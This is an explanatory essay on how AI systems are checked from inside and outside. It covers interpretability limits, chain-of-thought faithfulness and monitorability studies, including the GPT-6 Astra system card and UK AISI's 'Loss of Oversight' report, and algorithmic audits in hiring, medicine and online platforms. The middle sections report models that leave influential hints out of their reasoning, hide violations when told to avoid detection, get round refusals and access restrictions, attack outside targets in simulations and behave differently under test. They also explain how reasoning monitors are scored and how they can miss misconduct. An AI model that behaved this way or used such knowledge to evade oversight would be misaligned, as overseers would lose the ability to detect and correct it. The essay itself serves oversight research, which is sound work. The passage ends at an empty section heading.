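In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research can produce similar false findings. Probes, autoencoders and even experiments that alter a network can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues found the same weakness in saliency maps in 2018.

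More than one explanation can fit a trained network. Suppose a bank's network sends an application for manual review when exactly one of two credit bureaus reports a missed payment. The network might check whether either bureau reports one, then exclude the cases where both do. Or it might detect "only the first bureau" and "only the second" separately, then combine the results. Both procedures give the same answer for every possible application. Researchers could decide between them by altering an intermediate result, if they knew where the network stored it. But a large network has so many activations that some may match the intermediate results of each procedure.

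Versions of this problem occur in real models. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single pattern that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Two other patterns each produced their own task, but their sum produced a third, unrelated one. A researcher who tried only one strength would have given the pattern one meaning, with an experiment to support it. Hewitt disputes that a direction in the activations must correspond to one concept, but doesn't dispute that probes work well.

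The features that researchers find also depend on the tool they use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had separate features for more specific cases, and larger transcoders divided these cases further. Transcoders of different sizes can therefore produce different sets of features for the same model.

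Meloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state the rival explanations, test their own against them and report their uncertainty. The Dallas experiment partly meets this standard because memorisation was an explicit rival explanation and predicted a different result. Having two competing explanations matters less if both correctly predict what happens when somebody changes the model. It matters more to a court or a rejected applicant who wants the actual reason for a decision.

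### What people use in practice

Probes are the white-box tool best suited to routine use because they need so little computation. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe on 5,000 of them needs only about 5,000 multiplications per token, compared with about a hundred billion for a model with a hundred billion active parameters. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that it had put misuse-detecting probes into public versions of its Gemini models. It also found that probes trained on short texts can fail on long ones, and that probes work best alongside a slower AI classifier. A probe's alarm means the activations resemble those of past misuse, which can justify a closer look but doesn't explain what the model is doing.

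Neurons may be able to stand in for trained classifiers where labelled examples are lacking. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in specially altered models.

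The same study examined "unlearning", which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A regulator who only asked the model questions might see the same wrong answers whether the knowledge was hidden or removed. White-box access can reveal this important difference without anyone understanding the whole model.

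### What it would take to understand a whole model

Ameisen and colleagues describe a demanding test of their own graphs, in which researchers should be able to predict how changing any feature, at any layer, will affect any other feature. The predictions are reasonably accurate a few layers after a change but much less accurate many layers later, because the errors compound. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers in the field also set out to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it, including in future models. Someone who understood a whole model in this sense could correctly predict what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

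Current work is far from this. An attribution graph explains one token of output, and when the method works, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand it overall. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours. AI agents can do much of this work, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, but people then have to judge whether the agents' descriptions are right. The public evidence on neurons also comes from models with open parameters, and it is unknown how well it applies to the leading closed models.

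Researchers have come closest to a complete account for the addition of two numbers below 100. Only 10,000 such problems exist, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot exactly when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths, then combines them into 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers had also mislabelled several features when they relied on example texts, and discovered the mistakes only because they could check every possible sum. They have no such complete list of cases for a feature involved in refusing a request or judging an applicant.

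## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reaches its answers?

Current language models write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, and AI agents also do so between actions. People can read this *chain of thought* without special tools. If a bank used a language model to review loan applications, the chain of thought might show why the model recommended refusing a loan. How far the bank could rely on it depends largely on whether the model needed the text to reach its recommendation.

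### Why the text can be evidence, and why it can mislead

An ordinary language model passes its activations through a fixed number of layers once for each token, which limits how many steps it can work through in sequence before it has to write something. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the written text to a scratchpad. The model does part of a problem, writes down the result, and uses it as input for the next part. To multiply 381 by 350, it might write that 381 × 300 is 114,300 and 381 × 50 is 19,050, then add the two to get 133,350. If the model can't do the multiplication without those lines, they are part of the calculation, and a reader can see some of how the model got its answer.

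Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts how Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' written reasoning, or inserted mistakes into it, to test whether the models' final answers depended on it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

A model doesn't need to write down a step that fits into a single forward pass, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. Its account of such a step is closer to a post-hoc explanation, and the reason it gives may not be what produced the output. For example, an applicant's name could lower a loan recommendation while the model writes only about the applicant's debts.

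### The hint experiments

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models leave out something that influenced them. Their method, which Young later reused, works as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

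One of the six kinds of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Another put the answer in data attached to the question. The two versions of the question differ only in the hint, so the hint probably causes most switches in the model's answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account isn't necessarily complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly. When training led models to exploit hints for a reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

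Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually miss the influence. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the method.

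One objection is that these tests mistake an incomplete account for a false one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model's calculation is spread over many parallel operations, so any description in words must omit most of it. This is a fair defence of leaving out minor factors, but a weaker one when the omitted factor changed the answer. A loan applicant, for example, most needs to know about that factor.

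*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that the problem also occurs on standard test questions, without planted hints. For instance, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

### Reasoning too complex to leave out

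METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the hints had been too easy. It repeated part of the experiment with three of the hints, and every model it tested could use all three without writing down any reasoning.

METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to maths problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then gave the right answer, it had almost certainly used the clue. In one clue, two colleagues email about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, so the piece was 11 inches long. One colleague mentions that adding 4 gives the answer to the maths problem, 15. METR counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1 percent or less when it had to answer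 immediately.

In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the text plausibly omitted both the clue and the steps for working it out. A text passed if it included either. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a text that worked out 16 and then 23 would pass even if it gave a false source for the numbers. The models often failed the stricter standard of admitting that there was a clue, even when the clue was complex. METR's result is therefore consistent with the earlier experiments. It shows that the steps of a hard calculation usually appear in the text, but the text may still misstate where they came from.

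A model's written steps may be enough for monitoring. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3 percent of the runs in which the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those in which it hadn't. It did almost as well with clues so easy that the model could use them without writing out how, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the text contains no real solution. One weakness of the study is that the models normally ignored most clues, so METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues. The prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

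A later study, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026), supports METR's main point with a different design. It tested 11 models with simple hints and coded hints. One coded hint numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing X + D by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the remainder is 2, which stands for C. With simple hints, models silently chose the hinted answer 3 to 38 percentage points more often than without any hint. With coded hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed these hints generally worked them out in their written reasoning. However, the experiment can't show whether the models ignored the other coded hints because they couldn't solve them or because they were less inclined to use them.

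Dhoot and Hao also found that the boundary between easy and hard differs by model. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Models usually mentioned a hint even when they could have used it silently. Dhoot and Hao don't know why, and warn that training a model against monitors could make it stop mentioning hints.

These results make a chain of thought better evidence of a complicated plan than of a simple bias. An agent that sabotages a software project may have to work out what to change and how to make the change look innocent, whereas a loan model can mark down an applicant because of their name without any such reasoning. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose endorsers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, recommends monitoring models' reasoning for signs of intended misconduct,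 while accepting that some will go unnoticed. It also warns that developers' design decisions could remove this source of evidence.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing. OpenAI measures it with a set of tests by Guan and colleagues (2025), which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. One model performs a task, and another acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first one did. The tests are of three kinds:

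- *Intervention tests* change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- *Process tests* use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a certain theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property tests* ask about a property of the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program really solves a problem or only cheats its way past the checks.

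OpenAI also varies what the monitor can see in addition to the task. A reasoning-only monitor sees the chain of thought, an action-only monitor sees the outputs and the model's use of software tools, and a full-context monitor sees all of these.

The score has the name g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of two rates. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the simpler equivalent:

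g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 coding tasks. The monitor flags 32 of those 40, a true positive rate of 0.8, and 6 of the 60 honest runs, which leaves a true negative rate of 0.9. The score is their product, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags nothing would be right about 60 of the 100 runs but would score 0 × 1 = 0. One that flags everything would also score 0, and one that decides by coin toss would score about 0.25.

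The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so it can't show what share of a monitor's alarms would be false in ordinary use. It reflects the monitor as well as the model it watches, because a more capable monitor may find evidence in a text that a weaker one misses.

Intervention tests are also difficult because a hint may have no effect on many questions and models' answers vary by chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same tests on another developer's model, describes how to deal with this. Researchers collect 30 responses with the hint and 30 without. They use one set of responses to choose the questions on which the hint has an effect and another to calculate the score, because reusing the same responses would favour questions where the effect was partly luck.

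Even then, nobody knows which individual answers the hint changed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure that accounts for this. If a hint raises the share of correct answers from 20 to 80 percent, at least three-quarters of the correct answers given with the hint are due to it. A monitor that attributes 60 percent of those answers to the hint therefore scores 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8.

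Process tests raise no such problem, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) scores them by the true positive rate alone.

### GPT-6 Astra under ordinary conditions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI did nothing to influence what the monitors saw, Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. Astra's full-context score was also generally lower, but its action-only score was higher.

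Most of the decline in the reasoning score comes from shorter texts. At the medium setting for reasoning effort, Astra writes much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. Guan and colleagues had already found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. This seems to conflict with Chen's finding that chains of thought that left out hints were longer than those that mentioned them. Together, the two findings suggest that length helps mainly when the extra text contains reasoning needed to reach the answer.

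In one test on health questions and another on destructive actions, Astra remained less monitorable even when it wrote at length, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. The intervention shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument, as in the hint experiments. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal program design, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider this wording proof of deliberate concealment. GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the monitor, so part of the gap could be because it reads its own style of reasoning more easily.

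Astra's improvement in the action-only score is partly misleading. On the health questions and one set of science questions, its final answers mentioned the added information more often, which OpenAI counts as a real gain. In a test with a secret task, however, Astra scored better only because it hid the violation less skilfully. Some of the other gains came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

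The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also examined Astra. It measured how difficult competition maths problems can be before a model that writes no reasoning solves only half of them, and expressed that difficulty as a length of time. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. If the increase is roughly right, models can now solve many tasks without the written reasoning they used to need. The institute could generally understand the reasoning Astra wrote, but it was more compressed and contained more unclear phrases.

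When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't appear able to hide reasoning that it needed for a hard task.

Astra nevertheless did better on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model respects its instructions and limits. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic refusal of a command | 5% | 0% |
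| Continued after a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The last row needs more caution than the others because OpenAI identified misconduct in the coding tasks by having a monitor judge the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating evidence, some of the drop in flags could come from the monitor missing more misconduct. The first three tests measure what the model did, so this problem affects them less. All four are simulations, and Astra raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning more often than its predecessor did. In the institute's own simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use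 the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

OpenAI argues that Astra's better behaviour justified releasing it despite the decline in monitorability. The argument is reasonable for the kinds of behaviour OpenAI tested directly. It is weaker for subtle misconduct, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, because OpenAI itself says that one often can't tell this from an honest mistake by looking at actions alone.

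### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but made it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, *recurrent depth*, passes the activations through some layers several times before the model writes the next token. For example, a 40-layer model that runs its middle 20 layers three times performs 80 layers' worth of steps for each token, with parameters for only 40. According to Fortune (2026), this can save computing power but moves part of the reasoning out of the text. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Hashim quotes, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

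OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra cannot perform many more steps in sequence than GPT-4, a model from 2023, without writing anything down. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports his answer and accepts that the limit on the number of loops removes the worst fears, but still regards the design as a step towards more hidden reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's account and says it did not intend the shorter reasoning.

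In its launch announcement, OpenAI instead attributes the decline in monitorability to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps and its greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks. OpenAI measures this control by giving models instructions about the form of their reasoning. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent. The control increased during training, and OpenAI is still investigating why. It says it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning directly, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not responsible.

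That last statement concerns control over the text and doesn't establish why Astra can solve so much more without text. This is the change that recurrent depth would most directly explain, but other explanations are possible. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also need fewer written steps. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol can't separate these causes, but comparing otherwise similar models with and without repeated layers could.

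For monitoring, how much a model can do between one written token and the next matters more than the cause. Recurrent depth would make this easier to increase, but ordinary progress also increases it. Pachocki told reporters that he expects models' reasoning to keep getting harder to monitor. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model behaves well outside training, but it gives no figure for the limit in its system card.

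### Oversight that depends on temporary properties

UK AISI had warned about this kind of change four months before Astra's release, in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how people might lose the ability to inspect AI systems before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities.

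The report covers five sources of evidence. Each is useful because of how current models happen to work, so developers could unintentionally weaken oversight by changing how models work.

| Source of evidence | Why it works now | How it could erode |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Many harmful actions are obvious | Models recognise tests and behave differently in them, and subtle harm resembles honest error |
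| Chain of thought | Models need readable text for complex reasoning | Models do more of their reasoning without text |
| Internal activations | They contain concepts that people can recognise | Further training changes how models represent concepts |
| Memory | Systems store memories and exchange messages as text | Systems store them as lists of numbers, or keep changing their parameters during use |
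| Training for honesty | Some models can learn to report their own misconduct | The honesty may not carry over from training to real use |

In all, the report describes more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. Each is uncertain, but the report concludes that some loss of oversight is likely unless developers act. It also concludes that newer methods, including analysis of models' internals, are not mature enough to make up for that loss.

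Taylor's personal view is more relaxed, calling current oversight "Not great, not terrible". Evaluators can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, but they have more trouble when a model has a fault it can't describe.

The experts disagreed on several points that affect how serious the problem is. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four of them:

- They disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their activations will replace those that reason in text. If so, one of the strongest current sources of evidence would disappear.
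- Some were more confident than others that developers can prevent harm by watching actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones. The less this works, the more a developer has to know about the model before releasing it.
- They differed on how much a test that tempts a model to misbehave can show about its behaviour elsewhere.
- They also differed on whether a model trained to be open about its reasoning will remain so in real use.

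The conclusion rests mostly on the judgement of 25 experts, which can't show how widely the field shares it. The results for Astra provide some independent support. Taylor and colleagues had said developers should track models' ability to solve problems in a single pass, and four months later this ability had grown severalfold from one OpenAI model to the next. But Astra still reasons in readable text when a task is hard enough, so the most serious loss they describe hasn't happened.

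Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use several existing methods together, since a weakness in one may not affect the others. They also want developers to state which properties their safety claims depend on, measure those properties for each new model and forecast how long they will last. OpenAI published many of these measurements in its system card, which is how outsiders know about Astra's decline. Where current methods are likely to fail, Taylor and colleagues call for research on replacements, including better analysis of models' internals and more realistic tests.

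Its most specific advice is to keep the most informative evidence out of training. If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would detect less cheating in both cases. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend reserving some sources of evidence as an independent check, and choosing ones that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in training. They also ask developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to store enough records to reproduce an incident.

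## What can automated tests find out about a system from outside?

The journalists who found unequal error rates in COMPAS never saw its formula. Tests that use only inputs and outputs work even on a model that nobody understands, and a program can run thousands of them in an afternoon.

An *audit* is a systematic examination of a system against stated claims or standards. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) classifies audits by who does them, what they examine, how and when. In the loan example, the bank's risk department could audit the model before launch, or a regulator could audit a year of real decisions. Either could examine the model alone, the whole loan service including its forms and staff, or the way the bank supervises that service. They could use test inputs, code review or interviews, and audit once, at regular intervals or continuously. Outsiders usually have to wait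 until after launch, because earlier access requires an invitation or a law that grants it.

Diakopoulos regards black-box access as the minimum for auditing a model. In Scheffler (2026), *Opening AI's black box*, Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, defines audits more narrowly, as systematic probing without direct access to a system's internals.

### Four automated methods

A *paired test* sends a system two inputs that differ in one trait. Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 résumés to a screening program twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. In 900 pairs, both versions get the same result. In the other 100, the program accepts only the man's version 70 times and only the woman's 30 times. If the name made no difference, each of these 100 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.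 The auditor can conclude, without knowing how the program works, that the name affects some decisions.

In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan at the University of Washington used this method on language models that rank résumés. They put 120 names on more than 550 real résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests and women's names in 11 percent. Because the résumés were otherwise identical, differences in qualifications can't explain the results. But a paired test can miss discrimination through proxies. A women's college or a career break stays on the résumé when the name changes, and a program could mark applicants down for either.

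Paired inputs are less useful for a video feed, which depends on the user's past activity. Auditors instead use *scripted accounts*. A program opens a new account, gives it an age and a location, watches chosen videos for fixed times and records what the platform recommends next. It then repeats these steps with a second account that differs in one way, such as a lower age. Because two feeds can differ by chance, the auditor also needs pairs of identical accounts to measure how much they vary. Only a difference larger than this chance variation is evidence of an effect.

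Scripted accounts don't behave like real people, so auditors also ask volunteers to donate data, for example through a browser extension that records their feeds. Diakopoulos considers donated data more realistic than data from simulated users. However, volunteers may not be typical of the public, and their feeds reflect their own choices as well as the platform's. Donated data are therefore better than scripted accounts for measuring what people see, but worse for finding out what causes it.

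The remaining method watches for *drift*, a change over time in a model's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the right answers. A monitoring program stores a sample from when the model worked well and compares new data with it. Banks often use the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the bank's applicants used to be 30 percent low-income, 50 percent middle-income and 20 percent high-income, and are now 55, 35 and 10 percent. The three terms are about 0.15, 0.05 and 0.07, which add up to 0.27. By convention, a value above 0.25 indicates a large shift. The alarm means that the model now scores a different population. To find out whether its scores have become worse, the bank must wait to see who repays.

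A company can also change the model itself, and outsiders can look for this by repeating the same questions. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) ran the same 12,000 Google queries in 2024 and 2025, and collected 2.8 million results across 243 countries. Because the queries stayed the same, changes in users' habits could not explain changes in the results. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes a project that, according to Fortune (2025), put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected over 16 million responses. Some of the associations the models made shifted during the campaign, which a single test would have missed.

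### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent trials and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the system failed more often than about once in 1,000 uses, it would be unlikely to get through 3,000 trials without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives this approximate upper bound on the failure rate. A rate just under the bound would still mean almost 1,000 failures a day in a system with a million daily uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

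The trials must also be independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and had a program reword each one 100 times, the 3,000 results might provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, for which the upper bound is about 10 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which outsiders often can't check. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 percent users asked whom or what to vote for. A random sample of 3,000 US conversations would contain about 15 on elections and probably none asking for a voting recommendation. Even if the sample contained no errors, it would provide almost no evidence about how Claude handles such requests. An auditor interested in elections therefore has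 to write election questions, but the resulting error rate applies to those questions, and only the company knows how common they are in real use.

Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) cites this as one reason to keep measuring systems after release. More trials don't help if the model behaves well in all of them. They also miss a fault that appears only after a rare input, unless somebody happens to try that input. AI agents can search for such faults more widely than a fixed list of questions can, but they still have to find the right input.

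Outside tests can reveal a fault, but they usually don't show its cause. A developer might correct the system's answers to the auditor's questions while the same fault remains elsewhere. White-box access can help. In an example from Diakopoulos, an auditor with a model's parameters can train it further and check whether its safeguards survive.

### Hiring: New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city agency that enforces the law, explains that employers may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit.

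The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 45 percent of men, the ratio for women is

0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67

For tools that score applicants without selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so a ratio of 0.67 would justify a closer look.

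The ratio needs to be read together with the number of applicants. With 20 women and 20 men, selection rates of 30 and 45 percent mean 6 women and 9 men, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40 percent of the time. With 1,000 of each, chance is not a plausible explanation. Even then, the ratio doesn't show whether the two groups were equally qualified, and a paired test helps with that.

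Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.67 has met the audit requirement, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The audits are therefore meant to work by informing applicants, regulators and the public.

In a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no report may have no tool that the law covers. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, points out that the law covers only tools that play a predominant role in the decision, so an employer can avoid it by ensuring that managers have the main say.

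The enforcing agency had the power to question companies but found little. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a State Comptroller audit, published in December 2025, judged the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. Only two people complained in two years, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's complaint line reached the right place.

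Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because a rejected applicant sees only one result and can't calculate a selection rate.

### Medicine: a sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary program that regularly recalculates each patient's risk from the medical record. Its developer, Epic, reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without sepsis 76 to 83 percent of the time.

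Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model without opening it. They took its past scores for 38,455 hospital stays and used medical records to determine which patients had developed sepsis. Their study, published in 2021, found 2,552 such cases, about 7 percent of the stays. The model ranked pairs of patients correctly only 63 percent of the time. At the hospital's alert threshold, it produced these results:

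| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 18% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert (recall) | 33% |
| Alerts that were for sepsis (precision) | 12% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert but no timely antibiotics from doctors | 183 of 2,552 |

Doctors would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The last row best measures the benefit, since an alert adds little if doctors are already treating the patient. By that measure, the model could have helped in about 7 percent of sepsis cases.

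A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) used the timing of the scores to investigate what they were based on. When the researchers excluded scores calculated after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model ranked pairs correctly just 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Much of its apparent accuracy probably came from detecting signs of the doctors' suspicions in the record, in the form of orders for tests and drugs. Outside tests can therefore give clues about how a model works if researchers choose the comparison well.

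Both studies come from one health system, so the model may do better elsewhere. Epic has since revised it and recommends training the new version on each hospital's own patients. This should make the model fit those patients better, but it also makes a test at one hospital less informative about how the model performs at another.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed why hospitals also need to monitor for drift. In 24 American hospitals, sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent in early 2020 while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because so many were false. A program that only counted alerts could have detected the rise within days, without knowing which patients had sepsis.

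Hospitals now have better tools for this work. In 2024 Epic released Seismometer, a free program that lets hospitals measure a model's accuracy on their own records and compare it across groups of patients. It requires records of who became ill, so its results are delayed. Other tools check the inputs directly for changes. Kore and colleagues (2024) tested several on chest X-rays from before and during the pandemic. They found that tracking a model's accuracy was a poor way to notice that the images had changed, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images. A detectable change in inputs and a drop in accuracy can each happen without the other, so a hospital needs both kinds of tool.

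### Online platforms: the EU Digital Services Act

Before the German election of February 2025, the campaign group Global Witness set up new social media accounts that followed the country's four largest parties equally. It then looked at the party-political posts that platforms recommended to them from accounts they didn't follow. Of these posts, 78 percent on TikTok and 64 percent on X favoured the far-right AfD, which went on to win about 21 percent of the vote.

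The gap is large, but the test can't show what caused it. The recommendation systems might favour the AfD, its supporters might post more than others, or their posts might hold people's attention for longer. Researchers could start to separate these explanations if they had the platforms' figures for how many posts each party's supporters made and how many people saw them.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to such data. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must let qualifying researchers collect data that are already public, such as posts and their view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to request private data to study risks to society, including risks to elections. The procedure has several steps:

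1. The researcher applies to a national regulator and shows independence from commercial interests, sources of funding and plans to protect the data.
2. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets.
4. The regulator decides.

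Researchers can use this procedure to ask for the results of experiments that a platform ran on its users. Such experiments often give better evidence of cause than scripted accounts do, because the platform can change one feature for millions of real people. The regulators can also require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommendation system.

Platforms have not always cooperated. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms prohibited even eligible researchers from collecting the data with their own programs. Two months earlier, the Commission had reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome. Of these cases, Article 40 still does the most to address the weakness of outside tests, but researchers have to trust that the platform hands over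 complete data.

### Election information: a test of seven chatbots

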